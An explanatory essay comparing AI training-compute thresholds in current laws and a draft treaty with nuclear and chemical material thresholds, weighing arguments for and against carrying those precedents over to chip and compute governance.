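# How AI compute thresholds differ from thresholds on nuclear and chemical materials

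## What thresholds on materials and on compute measure

A legal threshold is a quantity at which a duty, control or prohibition begins to apply. Nuclear and chemical law has used thresholds in kilograms and tonnes for decades. Since 2023, governments have also set thresholds for artificial intelligence, based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Whether the nuclear and chemical rules are a good precedent for the AI rules depends a great deal on what each kind of threshold measures.

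A figure for plutonium describes material that is present, while a figure for compute describes operations that have already happened, perhaps months earlier. An inspector can weigh a store of plutonium, seal the container, and weigh it again a year later. The computing in a finished training run cannot be measured directly. The chips are in use for other work, and what remains is a file containing the model and some logs from which an engineer can reconstruct roughly how much computing the run took.

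### Why laws count things

A numerical threshold is cruder than a ban on "unsafe" handling of bomb material or "dangerous" AI, but a company can check it before starting work. Under such a ban, someone would have to decide what was unsafe or dangerous case by case, mostly after the fact.

The standard nuclear example is the significant quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. Holding that much is not an offence in itself, but the agency plans its inspections to detect if that much goes missing.

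The Chemical Weapons Convention sets its thresholds at larger amounts. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and textile dyes and a precursor of mustard gas. A workshop that uses a drum or two a year does not have to report it, but a plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne in a year must report this to its government, which declares the plant to the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague.

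The eight-kilogram threshold is based on the amount of material a bomb requires, with an allowance for losses in manufacture. The one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol does not correspond to any particular weapon, and makes sense only as the quantity below which the paperwork is not worth the effort.

California's AI statute, Senate Bill 53, shows fairly clearly what lawmakers want from a threshold. The state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a covered model every year, according to the online archive AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold in kilograms does well on all three criteria, and the argument for compute thresholds is that they do tolerably well too.

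### How a training run adds up

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers used to compute a prediction from text, images or sound. The numbers are the model's parameters, and their values after training are its weights. At the start of training, the parameters are more or less random. The developer's software feeds the model text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next one. The software compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

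Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition, and developers run it on chips that can do enormous numbers of both at once. One multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The thresholds count total FLOP, whereas chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) converts speed to a total for Nvidia's A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

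Total operations are easy to confuse with operations per second, even for people who write about these laws professionally. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands the unit in the American thresholds as operations "per second". So does *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the law firm ZwillGen. Under that reading, a threshold of 10^26 would describe a machine made of some 320 billion A100 chips, and the law would never apply to anybody.

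Nobody needs to count the operations one at a time. As each token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards from the error to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, 4 FLOP. That makes 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

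For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is around 190,000 A100s running at their rated speed for a week, and more in practice, because real clusters run well below that speed. A developer chooses both inputs to the estimate before the run begins, so the estimate can serve as a legal trigger in advance.

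The result is still an estimate. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for those the formula uses only the parameters that are active for a given token. If a tenth of the 400 billion parameters were active for each token, the total would drop to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the file would be the same size.

The example model's file is 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips to load it onto can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference, and it needs only the forward pass, which takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token for this model. A thousand-token answer therefore uses less compute than one A100 performs in three seconds at its rated speed. That is trivial compared with training, but about 45 billion such answers would match the whole training run, and a service with 300 million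 users asking one question a day would reach that number in five months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that inference compute for widely used systems eventually exceeds training compute by several orders of magnitude. A law that counts training compute leaves out nearly all the compute these systems use.

### What goes into the total

Inspectors who weigh plutonium must allow for measurement error, but nobody disputes what a kilogram is. With compute, there is some room to disagree about which operations to count, and Heim and Koessler point out that no standard method exists. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase of training on a large and varied body of data, and leave out failed attempts and later refinements.

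California's law counts the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ...". (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples; reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers.) The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. A recital in the EU's AI Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, so the EU's count includes a little inference.

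Heim and Koessler argue against counting fine-tuning compute toward a threshold. The evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and developers, often downstream ones, fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which would make measuring it each time impractical. They also found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and up to about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. With training compute growing fourfold a year, 14% amounts to about five weeks of growth. Leaving fine-tuning out therefore made little difference to the total, but these percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The paper also cites estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A small amount of additional compute can therefore greatly change what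 a model can do, even if the threshold doesn't count it.

A regulator has reason to care about total compute only because of what the model can do. Scaling laws connect the two. They are regularities that researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its loss, the size of its prediction errors. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute increases, provided data and parameters increase to match. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, nobody can tie an amount of compute to a particular harm in the way that 8 kg of material is tied to a bomb. Heim and Koessler themselves describe high uncertainty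 about how much risk corresponds to a given amount of compute. In this respect, a compute threshold is much more like the one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect, at 10^26 operations. Companies planning or running a larger training run had to notify the federal government, report how they were protecting the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The order also required anyone who possessed a computing cluster above a certain speed to report it, whatever they used it for. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 10^26 operations remains the reference point for most of the state bills, according to CSIS.

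| Law | Threshold | Standing in December 2026 | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, cybersecurity, reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public transparency report, incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework |
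| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers must also file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Signed 6 July 2026; main duties for large developers start in January 2027 and January 2028 | Much as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
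| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, together with other criteria | In force since 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred this year | Risk identification, assessment and mitigation |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked January 2025 | Notice to the federal government, reports on weight security and red-teaming |

The example model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold but below all the others. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission and carry out a programme of evaluations, but would have no obligations to California under SB 53. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates for about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and for three above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that more were on the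 way. Experts and EU governments were already urging the Commission to update its threshold.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The Commission's AI Office can also apply this label to a model below that threshold, and lighter duties on technical documentation and copyright begin at 10^23. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But these are penalties for neglecting the duties, and it is legal to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, or with 10^27.

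The American state laws are less demanding, and their stricter duties depend on revenue as well as compute. California's took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Any developer above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but a small developer's report need only give its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Every such developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

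New York signed the final version of its law on 27 March 2026, according to another firm, Davis Polk. It keeps the same two tiers and contains the nearest thing to a prohibition in any of these statutes. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This differs from a licence because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and nobody assesses the model. A first violation of the reporting duties can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each.

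Illinois adopts the same filing rule in January 2027. A year later, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish their frameworks and start hiring an outside auditor each year who has no financial interest in the company. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states. It is, but the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, so an audit can find that a company followed its framework even if that framework is weak.

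South Korea uses the same figure, 10^26 FLOP, as one of three criteria. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the other two as state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. ZwillGen explains that a model must meet all three, so exceeding the compute threshold is not enough on its own.

These laws mostly require developers to disclose information, and in Europe and South Korea also to assess and reduce risks. None of them bans a model because of its size. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a review of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires disclosure from a dye works with two tonnes of thiodiglycol, which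 is some reason to take the comparison with materials seriously.

Critics of the comparison rely on three claims about compute. First, training uses up compute, so no stock remains afterward for an inspector to find. Second, a given amount of compute yields more capability as methods improve. Third, training produces a file that anyone who has it can copy with almost no effort.

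## The case that the material precedents carry over

The main defenders of the comparison concede much of this, but they reply that governments can regulate the chips that provide compute rather than compute in the abstract. Chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, and a government can track them much as it tracks uranium and the plants that enrich it.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out this case in "The Compute-Uranium Analogy", an appendix to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compares two production lines. On the nuclear line, miners dig up ore and process it into yellowcake, a powder of concentrated uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so an enrichment plant has to raise that share to a few per cent for most power reactors, or to about 90% for a bomb. On the AI line, a factory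 turns raw materials into chips, and a developer uses the chips to train a model, which may be below or above some level of capability. Every step on both lines is slow, difficult and expensive, which gives inspectors a chance to watch it.

The nuclear threshold is an attractive model because the controls attached to it have more or less worked. Governments and the IAEA record who produces nuclear material, where it goes, and how it is used and disposed of. They pay most attention to enrichment capacity, which largely determines a country's breakout time, the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Few countries have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist has ever used one. Sastry and colleagues give the controls some of the credit. That is about as much as the evidence supports, since many governments had other reasons not to build a bomb. Sastry and colleagues suggest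 considering similar controls for chips, with serial numbers, tamper-proofing and inspections from the factory to the data centre.

The appendix argues that AI and nuclear technology can both be governed because each depends on something physical and scarce that a regulator can control. This argument doesn't require chips to resemble uranium physically, and the appendix acknowledges that they don't. Chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect at a port, and many of the methods for tracking nuclear material depend on radiation. The appendix also acknowledges that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself, and that published model weights would let people skip the training.

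### Four properties of chips

Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties, which they call detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration.

Large groups of chips are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon announced needs more than 25 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. The data centres that house such clusters can cover several football fields, and the authors cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the largest class, above 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. They admit that someone can find a data centre without learning what its computers are doing. The owner would have to report on its customers' work, which raises privacy problems.

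Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever has one can stop other people from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip that is busy with one job also can't do another. Ideas and data are different, because anyone who downloads them can pass them on. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Chips are also easy to count, and their speeds are known, so an inspector can work out the most training a cluster could have done in a given period. A site with 1,000 H100s, each rated at 990 trillion FLOP/s in the common 16-bit format, would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^26 FLOP. An inspector who has counted the chips can therefore rule out a run of that size in the past year without seeing any logs. This partly answers the objection that nobody can measure a finished training run.

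Chips look easier to control than nuclear equipment in that their supply is more concentrated. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls, lists dual-use goods, which have both civil and weapons uses. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips have only one company that can supply them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best AI chips, and it depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main kind of AI chip.

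Those figures are from 2024 or earlier, and the authors accept that the market could change. Export controls give the countries they shut out a reason to build their own supply chain, as China is doing. Still, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of a draft AI treaty, describes the same dependence on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in May 2026.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability because no regulator could find every copy in use, so they want controls before the model exists. They point out that governments already control the inputs to a technology when its misuse would be severe enough, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on precursors and the rules on nuclear materials.

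### What nuclear inspectors could teach

A regulator that can count chips in principle still needs countries to give it access. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) uses the history of nuclear inspections to examine whether governments could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty.

Baker looked at treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did fail. The IAEA's original system concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, and Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from one of them. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the inspectors did not notice.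 After Iraq's programme came to light in 1991, governments negotiated Additional Protocols, which give inspectors much wider access to undeclared sites.

The clean record of the Additional Protocols is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly any state is known to have tried to cheat under one. Baker calls the protocols nearly untested at finding secret weapons work. The IAEA also found the secret sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran mostly through tips from national intelligence agencies.

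Baker nevertheless arrives at "qualified optimism" about treaties on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, because most of the accounting methods transfer:

- Governments would declare the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, as they now declare nuclear material.
- Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips.
- They would compare buildings with the declared floor plans to find hidden rooms, and leave cameras behind.
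- At chip factories, monitors would check everything that left the site, as American and Soviet monitors did outside each other's missile plants.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips inspectors would have to examine each year:

chips to examine = F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the total number of chips, M is the number a cheat would need, p is the chance of catching the cheat, and F is the number of checks needed each year. Suppose the world had 20 million AI chips and a forbidden training run needed 100,000 of them. Inspectors checking once a year would need to look at only about 460 chips for a 90% chance of finding one that was missing. The IAEA aims for the same 90% with the most sensitive nuclear material. If the run needed only 200 chips, inspectors would need to look at about 230,000.

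Baker deliberately uses harsh assumptions, with 2.5 billion chips in total and a cheat needing only 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Inspectors would then have to carry out 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year. Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals, so the workload would be similar in scale. But sampling only catches declared chips that were later moved or altered. Undeclared chips are not on the list that inspectors sample from, so the plan depends heavily on monitoring the factories.

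Some nuclear methods don't transfer. Enrichment scatters distinctive particles that an inspector can pick up by wiping a surface with a cloth, and chips leave nothing like that. More seriously, nuclear inspectors have never had to work out what a computer has been calculating, and knowing where the chips are doesn't show whether someone is using them for a forbidden training run. For this problem, Baker relies on Yonadav Shavit's work on chips with built-in mechanisms for checking their use, such as an activity log that shows any tampering.

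The optimism therefore depends on two preparations. Engineers have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's secrets. Governments have to set up a limited inspection system early, with the legal powers to expand it later. Both have some precedent. Under the New START treaty, Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads while soft covers hid the design. The IAEA began with research reactors and took decades to reach its present powers.

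### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take the comparison much further by drafting a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Most of the draft's fifteen articles include notes on their precedents. The United States and China would lead, and a technical body would do the monitoring.

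| What the treaty counts | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Compute used for further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Compute used in any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Chips in one place or one network | Equivalent of 16 H100s | Owner must keep them in a declared, monitored facility |

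MIRI's 2026 summary keeps all four figures, which are very low compared with the thresholds in existing laws. None of those laws includes a ban. The ban begins at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. A model with 70 billion parameters would reach the limit after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, used three times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and because they expect methods to improve.

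The limit on further training deals with models that already exist. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025, and the weights of many were already public. The treaty can't stop people from running those, so the limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much.

The limit on chips makes the limits on compute enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could complete a training run that should have been reported, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one. The IAEA similarly inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a bomb. A hundred small clusters working together could in theory cut the two years to a week, so the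 treaty forbids owners from linking them and restricts research into training across scattered sites.

Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. They would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and destroy old chips only under supervision. New chips would be monitored from the factory onwards. For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code and give supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

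Countries have already done much of this with weapons. The START I treaty of 1991 required the two sides to exchange the locations of their strategic arms. The INF Treaty of 1987, on intermediate-range missiles, allowed inspections at former missile factories for thirteen years. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides the model for challenge inspections, in which one country can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another.

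Scher and colleagues also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty is arguably a closer match for a FLOP limit than any rule about uranium, because both limit the size of an event. But seismographs in other countries can detect a nuclear test, and no instrument can detect a training run in the same way.

The treaty's restriction on research has the weakest nuclear parallel. It would control or ban work on better AI chips and on ways to train general-purpose AI with much less compute. Scher and colleagues find a precedent in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone produces it. That law limited the spread of knowledge about bombs, but the AI restriction would also have to keep the threshold from going out of date, a problem the IAEA has never had with its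 8 kg figure for plutonium.

Scher and colleagues write that their precedents show that governments can carry out such a plan, but not that it would work. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress on Baker's first preparation, secure monitoring mechanisms inside chips, and thought these would likely take two to five more years to develop. Until then, their treaty relies on inspectors at the site or on switching the chips off.

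### How widespread the comparison is

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem each addresses.

Some comparisons between AI and nuclear technology deal with the technology's early years, for example the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before anyone had built a bomb. Others are about rivalry between states, and adapt ideas such as deterrence or the control of key materials. A large group concerns international institutions and agreements, including Baker's study and the many proposals for an "IAEA for AI". The rest draw lessons from nuclear power regulation for domestic safety rules, such as who should pay after an accident.

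Hatz searched for works that use nuclear history, so we cannot tell from the 43 works what share of researchers find the comparison convincing. Many of the 43 use it as a warning. Hatz also notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product-safety law, so the lowest threshold now in force for the most capable models comes from a different tradition.

The review's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology is often useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing strategy, examples of what to avoid, and justification for ambitious proposals. A historian can learn from the failure of a 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy without believing that chips resemble uranium. But applying a threshold from one field to the other requires a much closer similarity.

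### The argument in steps

Put together from these works, the argument for carrying the thresholds over has six premises:

1. **Scale.** Training a dangerous model takes a very large amount of compute.
2. **Control through chips.** Training uses up operations, but the chips that perform them remain. A regulator can find, count and withhold the chips, and can limit the operations that way.
3. **Stable meaning.** A given number of FLOP marks roughly the same level of danger from one year to the next.
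4. **Timely updating.** Where the meaning of the number drifts, officials can change it soon enough.
5. **Containment.** Control over training is also control over who ends up with a dangerous model.
6. **Track record.** Declarations, inspections and export controls have done a great deal to keep nuclear and chemical materials out of weapons.

Proponents conclude that compute thresholds, backed by control of the chips, can hold back dangerous AI as material thresholds have held back nuclear and chemical weapons.

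A threshold with a stable meaning needs less updating, and one whose meaning drifts is still usable if officials keep revising it, so each quality can partly substitute for the other. Containment has no such substitute, because counting chips cannot recover a model that has got out.

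## The case that the material precedents do not carry over

Critics of the comparison argue that nuclear controls worked because of particular facts about nuclear weapons, and that AI shares few of them. Some conclude that a compute threshold cannot work. Others conclude only that the success of nuclear controls is no reason to expect a compute threshold to work. The second claim is much weaker, and a critic who has defended only that one can easily go on to assert the first.

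### Keeping chips out of other hands

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. They describe the nuclear non-proliferation system as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear materials to countries that want electricity and refuse them to countries that want bombs. Such a cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that no input to AI does.

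Chips are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear and chemical materials. Horowitz and Kahn accept that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate the supply chain, but they doubt that this gives governments lasting control. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually. Better algorithms may also reduce the need for the best chips. In their view, export controls give a government more time, and it then has to decide how to use it.

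Another argument is that if open-weight models slightly behind the best ones are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, a state can get most of what it wants from AI without a stockpile of controlled chips.

Sastry and colleagues rate chips as highly excludable, meaning that an owner can keep other people from using a chip. That does not conflict with Horowitz and Kahn, who ask whether the countries that make chips can keep them from a large, rich country for decades.

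Recent evidence mostly favours Horowitz and Kahn on that question. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that American controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further. Even supporters of chip controls expect them to work only for a limited time. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for joint American and Chinese regulation, would track 98.5% of chips. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan assumes that untrackable compute will become feasible after ten years.

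Horowitz and Kahn exaggerate how different nuclear technology is. They contrast knowledge, which people can copy indefinitely, with raw materials that are finite and found in few places. But natural uranium is a fairly common metal, and reactors produce plutonium. The plants that enrich uranium and separate plutonium are scarce, though a determined country can learn to build them, as Pakistan and North Korea did.

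Some differences between nuclear materials and AI compute remain. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, point out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without the special materials, however good their physicists are. In AI, better methods can partly replace chips.

Excludability, which matters a great deal for a ban, matters very little for a reporting law. California can require a transparency report without keeping chips away from anyone.

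### General-purpose use

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that AI and nuclear weapons both depend on finite physical inputs that few actors possess, but they think the two have no other important similarities.

The main difference Klyman and Piliero see is that civil and military uses can be separated for nuclear technology but not for AI. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich. Inspectors therefore know what counts as a violation. With AI, they argue, the same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

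The line between civilian and military nuclear activity is less clear than critics of the comparison suggest. France separates plutonium from spent fuel for use in power stations, and centrifuges that enrich uranium to a few per cent can also enrich it to 90%. Still, a country has very few innocent reasons to enrich uranium to 90%, whereas companies train large models for many ordinary purposes.

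In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a blogger who advised the US government on chip export controls, objects that strict control over AI chips would intrude on the privacy of everyone who uses them, because the chips are general-purpose goods. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but a government can control uranium without monitoring how people use electricity. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, calls AI chips "omni-use", whereas nuclear technology is dual-use.

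A mechanism that could detect the dangerous uses and ignore the rest would solve much of this problem. Baker's optimism about AI treaties relied on Yonadav Shavit's work towards one. thedavidsj spent months looking for such a mechanism and concluded that there probably wasn't one. Whoever ran a strict control system would also hold great power, and could use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. Supporters of compute governance accept part of this argument. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of Sastry and colleagues' paper, warns that control over compute can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes.

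Alexander replies to such objections in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten) by comparing Plan A's rules with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, as drug factories and pharmacies do. The drug rules annoy doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and nobody blames the rules for creating a police state. Most people would notice chip rules even less, because an H100 costs about $40,000 and no ordinary laptop contains one.

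Alexander admits that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. It might also temporarily tax consumer electronics if production grew so much that someone could secretly link enough phones and laptops to train a leading model. That would currently take an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

The comparison with Xanax works well for registering factories but less well for checking what the chips are doing. A pharmacy records who bought the pills. Under Plan A, a data centre that trains AI would have to be able to prove which code it was running, which is much closer to what thedavidsj fears.

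Thiodiglycol is a better counterexample to the argument from general-purpose use, though these critics hardly mention chemicals. It has harmless uses as well as weapons uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations only from large users. General-purpose use is therefore a good reason to keep a threshold high and its duties light, but not to go without one.

A compute threshold burdens more people the lower it is set. The American state thresholds of 10^26 operations affect only a handful of companies. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024, argues that they reduce the burden of regulation, because the alternative is to run expensive safety tests on every new model, including those from startups. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100s, which could cover university departments and small firms with no interest in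 building superintelligence. The objection from liberty is therefore strong against the treaty but weak against the existing laws.

### Continuous value

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a nuclear weapon's strategic value is binary, because even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position. That is why Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine. A somewhat better version is somewhat more useful, so there is no obvious point at which keeping it from a rival becomes decisive.

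A gradual rise in danger doesn't rule out a threshold. Driving also becomes more dangerous gradually as speed increases, and governments still set speed limits. The limit is partly arbitrary, but drivers know what it is and police can enforce it. The one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol is arbitrary in the same way.

The value of compute rises continuously, which does make a prohibition between rival states harder to sustain. A country that stops just below a compute limit gives up an advantage, and can recover a little of it with each small step past the limit. Its rivals would find it hard to justify a confrontation over any one of those steps, whereas governments have gone to war over the prospect of a first bomb.

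The one exception Horowitz and Kahn allow is superintelligence, which might have binary value if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to prevent superintelligence, so the two sides disagree less about whether AI's value is continuous than about whether to plan for superintelligence.

### Agreement about the danger

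OpenAI suggested in 2023 that AI might need something like the IAEA. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) doubted this for a different reason, which was that nobody had established a credible path by which AI would destroy the world, whereas everyone could see how nuclear weapons might. Stewart concludes that states act together only once they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. According to *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Digital Watch's summary of the full *Bulletin* article, Stewart wants researchers to identify specific paths to catastrophe before anyone designs controls.

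Afina and Lewis wrote in the same month that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential risk from AI. They contrasted this with the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which had demonstrated the danger of nuclear weapons before governments founded the IAEA. Armies had also used poison gas on a large scale long before the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The US government has since acted on AI without a disaster like Hiroshima. In 2026, Alexander recounts, it temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards. But this was a government dealing with a company in its own country, and Stewart's claim is about rival states acting together. The nuclear and chemical examples still suggest that a disaster comes before that kind of cooperation.

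Stewart's objection is the only one in this section that could disappear over time. If the major powers came to agree about the danger from AI, the IAEA would become a more useful model, although chips would still be general-purpose goods.

### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the best-known attack on compute thresholds themselves, argued that thresholds "as currently implemented" were likely to fail. It did not use the nuclear comparison. Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere. At the time, the only compute thresholds of this kind were in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act, and no deployed model had reached the American one.

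Hooker's central claim is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models were regularly beating much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute also depends on the amount of training text. The smaller model would use as much compute as the larger one if it trained on 22 times as much text. But Hooker also lists techniques that do save compute, such as removing duplicate text from the training data or training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

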